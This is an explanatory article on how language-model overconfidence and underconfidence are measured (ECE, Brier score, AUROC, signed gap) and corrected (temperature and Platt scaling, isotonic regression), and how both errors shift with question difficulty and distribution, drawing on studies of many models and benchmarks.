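# Overconfidence and Underconfidence in Language Models on Unfamiliar Kinds of Questions, and How to Correct Each

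## How overconfidence and underconfidence are measured and corrected

A language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives that the answer is correct, expressed in words, numbers or token probabilities. On a set of questions, a model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than the share of answers it gets right, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower. It is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level, so about 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence are right.

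People and programs act on these numbers. A company might show customers only answers with confidence above 80% and send the rest to a human reviewer. If the model is overconfident, wrong answers reach customers. If it is underconfident, the reviewer gets many answers that needed no review.

Overconfidence is the older concern. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small image classifier of 1990s design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network that was more accurate but very overconfident. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports underconfidence in a released model, which had an average confidence of 55.3% and an accuracy of 76.7%. The same model can make both errors. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found overconfidence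 on difficult tests and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lowering confidence helps on the difficult tests but hurts on the easy ones, so anyone correcting a model first needs to know the direction of its error.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ask the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. That probability is the model's stated (or "verbalized") confidence.

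Token probability requires access to the model's output distribution. A model writes an answer as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. The plain product of these probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, take the geometric mean:

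$$c_{\text{token}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i \mid r_{<i},\, x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $r_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.71. This number measures how likely the wording is, so a true answer in unusual wording scores low.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced the measure. The researcher samples an answer, puts it in a prompt with the question and the options true and false, and records the probability of "true". In that paper, when the prompt held no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%.

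Self-consistency measures confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree, so it needs neither a stated number nor access to probabilities. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw, say, 20 answers to the same question and take the fraction that match the answer being scored. A mistake that the model makes every time therefore gets high confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. All three supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight.

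Whether a study reports overconfidence or underconfidence can depend on the source of the confidence score and on the prompt. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets (20 combinations) and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its token probability. When a bare question preceded the answer, average token confidence was 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. When the prompt that had produced the answer preceded it, the average was 0.732 and confidence was above accuracy in all 20. Stated confidence also changes with the prompt, but by less. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning or the answers, stated confidence shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of answers across a cutoff of 0.8. A claim that a model "is underconfident" is therefore incomplete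 unless it specifies the source of the confidence score and the prompt.

### Four measures

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Write $c_i$ for its confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. The Laya model is underconfident by about 21 points, with $G = 0.553 - 0.767 = -0.214$.

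Expected calibration error (ECE) is the more common measure in the literature. It sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr|$$

Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error. An ECE of 0.15 fits both a model that is 15 points overconfident and one that is 15 points underconfident. Splitting the sum into a part $O$ from the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and a part $U$ from the bins where it falls short recovers the direction. Then $\mathrm{ECE} = O + U$ and $G = O - U$, so ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap, and the two are equal only if no two bins err in opposite directions. Laya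 was underconfident in every occupied bin, so its ECE equalled the absolute gap, and it was 0.2142 with 10, 15 or 20 bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, give a way to estimate an overconfident and an underconfident part without bins. They also point out that binned ECE tends to be too high. In a finite sample, a bin's accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and the absolute value counts every such difference as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero.

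The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

The Brier score needs no bins, and it rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones as well as for calibration. Like ECE, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it also depends on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right with frequency $a$. Its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. If $q = 0.75$, a model with $a = 0.60$ is overconfident by 15 points and has a Brier score of 0.2625, while a model with $a = 0.90$ is underconfident by 15 points and has a Brier score of 0.1125, less than half as high.

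ECE has a related problem when two models differ in accuracy. If both assign 100% confidence to every answer, the more accurate one has the lower ECE even though it is no more cautious. Across 40 pairwise model comparisons, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. When they controlled for accuracy, for example by using only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the ranking of the two models often reversed. The same caution applies to a single model when the questions change, because its accuracy changes too and affects both scores.

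Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

If a model gives two right answers confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.4, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs. AUROC is therefore 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving all four confidences leaves AUROC at 0.75, but mean confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.35 while accuracy stays at 0.5, so the signed gap switches from overconfidence to underconfidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the general result that applying a strictly increasing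 function to confidence never changes AUROC. A model with a high AUROC can therefore be over- or underconfident by any amount, and rescaling cannot fix confidences that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

It is not settled which source of confidence best separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds agreement slightly better on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the comparison covers only 50 questions and its uncertainty intervals are wide. On the mathematics competition AIME, every source was weak. The stated confidences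 barely varied and averaged 0.92, although the model got almost everything wrong. Only 3 of the 50 replies contained a usable confidence number.

### When the direction is hidden

All of these measures describe a model on a particular set of questions. Distribution shift is a difference between the questions used to fit a model or a correction and the questions it is later applied to. The new questions may be harder or easier, cover another subject, or require another format, such as free text instead of multiple choice. A shift can turn overconfidence into underconfidence, or the reverse, even if the model stays the same.

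Suppose a model is 75% confident in every answer and gets 60 of 100 law questions and 90 of 100 biology questions right. All 200 answers fall into one bin, where accuracy is also 75%. The pooled ECE and the pooled signed gap are therefore both 0, even though the model is overconfident by 15 points in law and underconfident by 15 points in biology.

No function of confidence alone can repair this, because it must map 0.75 to the same value $m$ in both domains. The gaps are then $m - 0.60$ in law and $m - 0.90$ in biology, and their absolute sizes add up to at least 30 points whatever $m$ is. Moving $m$ to 0.60 closes the gap in law but doubles it in biology. The Brier score reflects the loss, since it is 0.1875 for the pooled questions and would be 0.165 if the model gave 0.60 in law and 0.90 in biology. But a reader can't tell from 0.1875 alone that an improvement is available, or in which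 direction confidence should move.

Whether the pooled gap is zero also depends on the mix of questions. If a share $w$ of the questions is law, accuracy is $0.9 - 0.3w$ and the pooled gap is $0.3w - 0.15$. The same model is therefore 9 points overconfident at a law firm where 80% of the questions are law and 9 points underconfident at a laboratory where 20% are.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured the open model LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. ECE over all subjects together was lower than ECE within most single subjects, because overconfidence in some cancelled underconfidence in others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for regions of over- and underconfidence without naming any subjects in advance. Their method learns to place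 questions close together if the model errs on them in a similar way, then averages the signed errors of neighbouring questions. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, such regions were common but not universal. For some pairs of model and benchmark, the error was much the same everywhere. Pooled ECE is therefore sometimes adequate, but confirming this requires breaking the results down by kind of question.

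A stricter standard called multicalibration rules out the cancellation. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines it as calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. In the example, a correction would need both the domain and the confidence as inputs to meet this standard. Multicalibration protects only the groups someone chose to include, a limitation that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out to remove.

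### How calibrators work

A calibrator is a function that converts a model's raw confidence into a corrected probability. It is fitted on labelled examples (answers already marked right or wrong) and then applied to new answers. The model and its answers don't change.

Two common calibrators work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\operatorname{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below. With $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, they are

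$$\text{temperature scaling: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \sigma\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted positive number, the temperature $T$. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the log-odds by 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 0.75. Dividing by 0.5 squares the odds, which gives 81 to 1, or about 0.99. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward even odds, and a temperature below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) reports that the statistician David Cox used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether a forecaster's probabilities vary too much or too little.

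Fitting the temperature $T$ means choosing the value with the lowest log loss on the labelled examples. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Mattei and Loureiro show that exactly one value is best if the labelled set contains at least one misclassified example. If it contains none, the fitted temperature goes to zero and the corrected probabilities go to 0 or 1. A small set of easy questions can contain no misclassified examples by chance. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard, but the calibrator then cannot raise a confidence of 0.75 to 0.90, so it cannot correct the typical underconfident model.

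The table shows the same raw confidences under three settings. The last column uses Platt scaling with slope $a = 1$ and intercept $b = -1.25$.

| Raw confidence | Temperature 2 | Temperature 0.5 | Slope 1, intercept −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Temperature cannot move a confidence from above 0.50 to below it, as the row for 0.60 shows. Suppose the model is right only 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.60. The log-odds of 0.60 are +0.41, and the log-odds of 0.30 are −0.85. Dividing +0.41 by a positive temperature always leaves a positive number, so the corrected confidence stays above 0.50 however large $T$ becomes, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to just over 20 at best. Adding an intercept of −1.25 to +0.41 gives about −0.85, which corrects the confidence to 0.30.

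This limit applies to the binary case, where the confidence is a single probability that the answer is right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, temperature can be applied to the model's scores for all four, and raising it moves the favoured option's probability toward 0.25. If the favoured option has 0.60 and the rest share 0.40 equally, a temperature of about 6 lowers it to 0.30. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature never changes which option has the highest probability. It therefore cannot change a yes-or-no judgment about correctness from "probably right" to "probably wrong".

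A temperature above 1 raises probabilities that are below 0.50. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers 0.90 to 0.75 but raises 0.30 to 0.40. If the answers at 0.30 were right only 20% of the time, this correction would make the model more overconfident there. An intercept moves every probability in the same direction, down if it is negative and up if it is positive. That suits a model that always errs in one direction, but it is dangerous if the direction changes with the questions. An intercept that correctly lowers 0.60 to 0.30 in one domain would also lower 0.65 to 0.35 in a domain where answers at 0.65 are right 90% of the time, widening the gap there from −25 points to −55.

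Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula for its shape. It chooses the height of each step to minimise the squared error on the labelled examples. Suppose there are 20 answers at each of four confidence levels, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, and the accuracies are 0.60, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.85. Accuracy is lower at 0.80 than at 0.60, so the method merges those two levels and gives both their average accuracy, 0.70. The result maps 0.50 to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.70, and 0.95 to 0.85, which raises confidence at the low end and lowers it at the high end in one fit. However, 0.60 and 0.80 are now tied, which can alter AUROC. The method also needs more labelled data than one that fits a formula, because it sets each step using only the few answers near it.

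All three methods use only the confidence, so none of them can correct both law and biology in the example. A temperature of 0.5 maps 0.75 to 0.90, which is exactly right for biology but leaves law 30 points overconfident. Raising the temperature to about 2.7 maps 0.75 to 0.60, which is exactly right for law but leaves biology 30 points underconfident. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but they assumed that the labelled examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, having the new questions without their answers does not make up for the missing labels. Afrin and Shihab consider any procedure that has labels only for the old questions and makes no further assumptions. They prove that there are always two new question sets that the procedure cannot distinguish, and that its average calibration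 error is at least 25 points on one of them.

### The answer-or-abstain rule

How much a gap costs depends on what someone does with the confidence. The standard model is a test on which the answerer may decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule with a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1: a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score of answering is

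$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model scores higher on average by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. With $t = 0$, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Most benchmarks work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten, and nine of them mark answers simply as right or wrong.

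At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, which is also the figure in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).) Suppose an overconfident model reports 0.85 for an answer of a kind it gets right 60% of the time. It answers because 0.85 is above the threshold, and its expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. An underconfident model reports 0.65 for an answer of a kind it gets right 90% of the time. It abstains and scores 0, though answering would have an expected score of $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = +0.6$. Each model scores 0.6 points less per question than it would with the better choice, but only the overconfident one gives users wrong answers. The underconfident one has lower coverage, the share of questions that get an answer.

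The two losses match here because 0.60 and 0.90 are equally far from 0.75. In the worst case, underconfidence loses 1 point, the value of a correct answer, while overconfidence loses $t/(1-t)$, which is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and a third of a point at 0.25. Overconfidence is therefore the worse error when the threshold is strict, and underconfidence when it is lenient. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version in which a correct answer earns $1 - t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and the expected score of answering is $p - t$. This version leads to the same decisions, but the scores stay bounded as $t$ approaches 1.

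A prompt can state the scoring rule and let the model decide whether to answer, or a program can apply an external threshold $t$, releasing an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds it. With an external threshold, miscalibration matters only if it changes whether the answer is released. If a model reports 0.95 confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, it is 15 points overconfident, but this does no harm at $t = 0.75$ because 80% also exceeds the threshold.

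The model that is 75% confident in both law and biology does badly at thresholds on either side of 0.75. At $t = 0.70$, the program releases every answer and scores an average of 0.17 points per question, whereas releasing only the biology answers would score 0.33. At $t = 0.80$, it releases nothing and scores 0, whereas releasing only the biology answers would score 0.25. So although the model's pooled ECE is 0, it loses points to overconfidence in law at the lower threshold and to underconfidence in biology at the higher one.

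## Eleven models tested on easy and hard questions

In the law and biology example, confidence stays at 75% while accuracy moves between 60% and 90%. Michael and colleagues measured how close real models come to this pattern. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance, and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. They class the other six as chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

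Each model answered questions from six sets and stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a probability for every option, and the probability of its favoured option counted as its confidence. The researchers kept only questions to which all eleven models gave a readable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions.

Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall. The table gives the averages for each set, calculated from the study's results for each of the eleven models. Gaps are in percentage points, rounded after subtraction.

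| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
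| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 69% | 52% | +17 |

On the two easiest sets, SciQ and SAT-EN, every model except the smaller Llama was underconfident. Overconfidence was greatest overall on the logic puzzles. Accuracy there averaged 59%, but no model scored close to that. Four got more than 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Those seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Of the four strong models, o3 was underconfident by 15 points and the other three were overconfident by 1 to 4. The same test can therefore be easy for one model and hard for another, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee underconfidence.

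The results for o3 are close to the invented example. It was underconfident on the trivia, logic, reading and science questions, with average confidence between 76% and 83% and accuracy between 86% and 98%.

HaluEval's results mean something different because the models didn't answer its questions. The prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and asked for the probability that it was correct. Almost half of these answers were deliberately false. The 52% in the table is the share of true answers, which is the same for every model and doesn't measure difficulty. A positive gap here means that a model gave false answers too high a probability. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the supplied answers an average probability of 96%, and o3 gave them 54%.

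### LifeEval

Science questions and logic puzzles differ in difficulty, but also in subject, format and text length, any of which could affect confidence. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same.

Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and minimum age, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. There are 808 combinations of sex, minimum age and radius.

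No real person's death settles the answer. The researchers instead calculated the true probability that the guess falls within the radius, using life tables from the US Social Security Administration. For each age $i$, a life table gives $q_i$, the probability that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. The chance that someone who has reached age $a$ will also reach age $i$ is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between:

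$$S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The chance of dying at age $i$ is then $S_i\,q_i$. For a guess $k$ and a radius $r$, the true probability is the sum over all the ages that the guess covers:

$$P(k,r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Suppose someone who has reached 100 has a 40% chance of dying in each year of age from then on. The chance of dying at 100 is 0.40, at 101 it is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, at 102 it is 0.144, and at 103 it is 0.086. With a radius of one year, a guess of 101 covers ages 100 to 102 and has a true probability of 0.78, while a guess of 102 covers ages 101 to 103 and has a true probability of 0.47. A model that states 60% confidence in each guess is 18 points underconfident in the first and 13 points overconfident in the second.

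A guess of 101 earns the best possible score here, 0.78. The study defines a question's difficulty as one minus this best score, or 0.22 in this example. Difficulty therefore comes from the life table and doesn't depend on how any model performs.

Averaged over all questions, the best achievable score was 56.8%. Ten of the models scored between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were close to the best possible, and most of their calibration error came from their stated confidence. At the one-year radius, the models were overconfident by about 25 points, stating an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius, the same models were underconfident by about 12 points on the same kind of question, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

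### How far confidence follows accuracy

For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every difficulty. If a model's guesses are near the best possible, a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, so a question that is 10 points harder adds about 2 points of overconfidence for reasoning models and 7 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

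The two groups overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model in this study, had a slope of 0.192, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.327. Claude Haiku 3 was at the extreme, with a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%. It gave roughly the same confidence at every radius.

The results at the two end points also give a rough rate for all eleven models together:

$$\frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} \approx 0.56$$

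Confidence rose by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. A straight line through the two end points crosses perfect calibration at an accuracy of about 66%, with overconfidence below and underconfidence above. That figure is interpolated from two averages on one task and does not apply to all models or tasks. Claude Haiku 3 switches from overconfidence to underconfidence near 80% because that is the confidence it usually gives. On the trivia questions of BoolQ, where accuracy was 82%, the line predicts underconfidence of 7 points, but the models were overconfident by 10.

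The reasoning models may have done better on LifeEval because they had memorised the life tables, which are public. A language model acting as judge found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. Among responses without such signs, the average slopes hardly changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. But only 35 to 45 such responses remained for each of those three models, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence that memorisation doesn't fully explain the advantage. The judge found no sign of the tables in 692 of its 751 responses, and the model's slope on those was 0.177.

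### Real effect or statistical artefact?

Psychologists have documented the hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s, often with general-knowledge questions. Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. Accuracy therefore drops much more than confidence when questions get harder, which produces overconfidence, and rises above confidence when they get easier, which produces underconfidence.

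In 2000 the psychologists Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued that the effect almost disappears once researchers correct several methodological problems. One of these arises when researchers use the same answers both to decide which questions are hard and to measure overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a model is 75% confident in every answer, has a 75% chance of getting each one right, and takes many tests of 20 questions. By luck it will get 17 right on some tests and 13 on others. The tests with 17 right will look easy and show 10 points of underconfidence, and those with 13 right will look hard and show 10 points of overconfidence, although the model is perfectly calibrated.

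If a model gets everything right, its confidence can only be accurate or too low, and if it gets everything wrong, only accurate or too high. Random errors near either end of the scale therefore also push average confidence toward the middle.

LifeEval avoids the first problem because its difficulty comes from the life table and its score is a probability, so a lucky or unlucky run can't make a question look easy or hard. Confidence is still limited to between 0% and 100%, but those limits can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Random errors around 9.6% would need a standard deviation of more than 60 points to raise average confidence to 34.2% only because confidence can't go below zero.

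LifeEval also casts doubt on describing the models' confidence as "noisy". If a model's confidence were correct on average with some random error added, it would average about 9.6% at the narrowest radius. The models' averages were instead closer to the middle of the scale. A forecaster who can't tell easy questions from hard ones might reasonably give similar answers, staying close to its usual success rate.

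*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to separate noise from this kind of compression. Five models and people recruited online answered automatically generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. The people were right 66% of the time and 70% confident, while the models were overconfident by 20 to 60 points. If noise were the only problem, accuracy would change by less than one point for each point of confidence, because some of the variation in confidence would be meaningless. The people fit this pattern, with accuracy changing by about half a point. For GPT-4o and o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, accuracy fell by about 25 points when confidence fell by 10, so their confidence moved in the right direction but far too little.

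LifeEval's questions state the radius, so any model can notice that one year is a narrower target than twenty. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well models judge difficulty that is harder to see, as in a logic puzzle. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tracked difficulty well on LifeEval, but on the logic puzzles it was 81% confident and 42% accurate. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found something similar on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

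### Asking for confidence before the answer

If generating an answer makes a model too sure of it, one remedy is to ask for the confidence separately. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called answer-free confidence estimation. The model is shown ten questions and, without answering them, estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. A separate prompt asks for the answers. The usual method asks for an answer and a confidence together.

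They compared the methods on high school, college and expert-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA. The three models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, GPT-4o's ECE fell about 43%, from 23.2 to 13.2 points. (The paper prints 58% for GPT-4o, but its table swaps the averages of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.) The average hides opposite results on hard and easy questions, as these examples show. The accuracy figures are from the answer-free method.

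| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, usual method | ECE, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chemistry | GPT-4o | 38% | 48.5 | 16.1 |
| Expert physics | Claude 3 Sonnet | 27% | 55.6 | 16.7 |
| High school biology | GPT-4o | 95% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| College biology | Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 4.2 | 17.1 |
| College biology | Llama 3 70B | 90% | 1.4 | 17.1 |

In the last row, at least 7 of the 17.1 points must be underconfidence. Llama was right 90% of the time, so even 100% confidence in every answer would have made it only 10 points overconfident. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

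The answer-free method can also overcorrect on hard questions. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o was 87% confident and 31% accurate with the usual method. With the answer-free method it was 25% confident and 36% accurate, so it went from 56 points overconfident to 11 points underconfident. (The paper gives an ECE of 6 for the second result, which can't be right if the gap is 11 points.) On 100 questions from NQ-open, where accuracy was 74% with either method, confidence fell only from 77% to 75%.

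For Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama, confidence stayed fairly flat across difficulty levels and mainly became lower, much as it would with a negative intercept in Platt scaling. GPT-4o's confidence became more sensitive to difficulty, which would help correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. But an estimate such as "7 out of 10" doesn't show which three answers to distrust, so a program that decides whether to release each answer needs a separate confidence estimate for each one.

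### Current models on hard exams

The models in these experiments are old by late 2026, and newer ones get many more questions right, but harder tests still expose large gaps. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult academic questions, and GSM8k, which has simple maths problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model stated its chance of settling each conjecture before it tried, and the researchers counted only a computer-checked proof or counterexample as a success. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text.

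| Model | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 55% | 20% | +35 |
| o3 | GSM8k | 84% | 97% | −13 |
| o4-mini | Humanity's Last Exam | 77% | 18% | +59 |
| o4-mini | GSM8k | 99% | 97% | +2 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% | +51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming a text's author | 43% | 5% | +38 |

o3 is overconfident on the hard test and underconfident on the easy one, as the hard-easy effect predicts. o4-mini is much less overconfident on the easy test, but not underconfident. Although o3 had the lowest calibration error of the models that Han and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam, its stated confidence was hardly informative. When they replaced it with random numbers from 0 to 100, the calibration error rose only from 34 to 36. On a test where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration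 error by stating lower confidence, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had the reverse combination. Its probabilities were much too high, and giving every conjecture a 50% chance would have scored better (a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.351). But its ranking was useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. It also made these estimates before attempting an answer, so separating confidence from answering does not always prevent overconfidence.

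However, both of these hard tests select for overconfidence. The model picked only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. If its estimates contain random errors, a list made this way will contain disproportionately many overestimates. For Humanity's Last Exam, human reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. That favours questions that look easier to a model than they are. Some of the overconfidence on such tests therefore comes from the choice of questions, and a correction fitted on these tests would probably lower confidence too much on ordinary questions.

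On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model now gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39. The page doesn't give average confidence, and at this accuracy an error of 39 could in principle be overconfidence or underconfidence. The first models tested had accuracies below 10% and errors above 80, which can only be overconfidence.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) evaluated eight models on MMMU-Pro, another hard test, which combines images with text. All eight were overconfident, by between 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model. Their accuracies ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%.

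Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether current models are overconfident or underconfident, though. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

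The usual pattern reversed on the unknowable questions. Although these were as hard as questions can be, even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of a random guess among four options being right, but they were right more often than that. Models seem to report low confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable, but not when a hard question looks ordinary.

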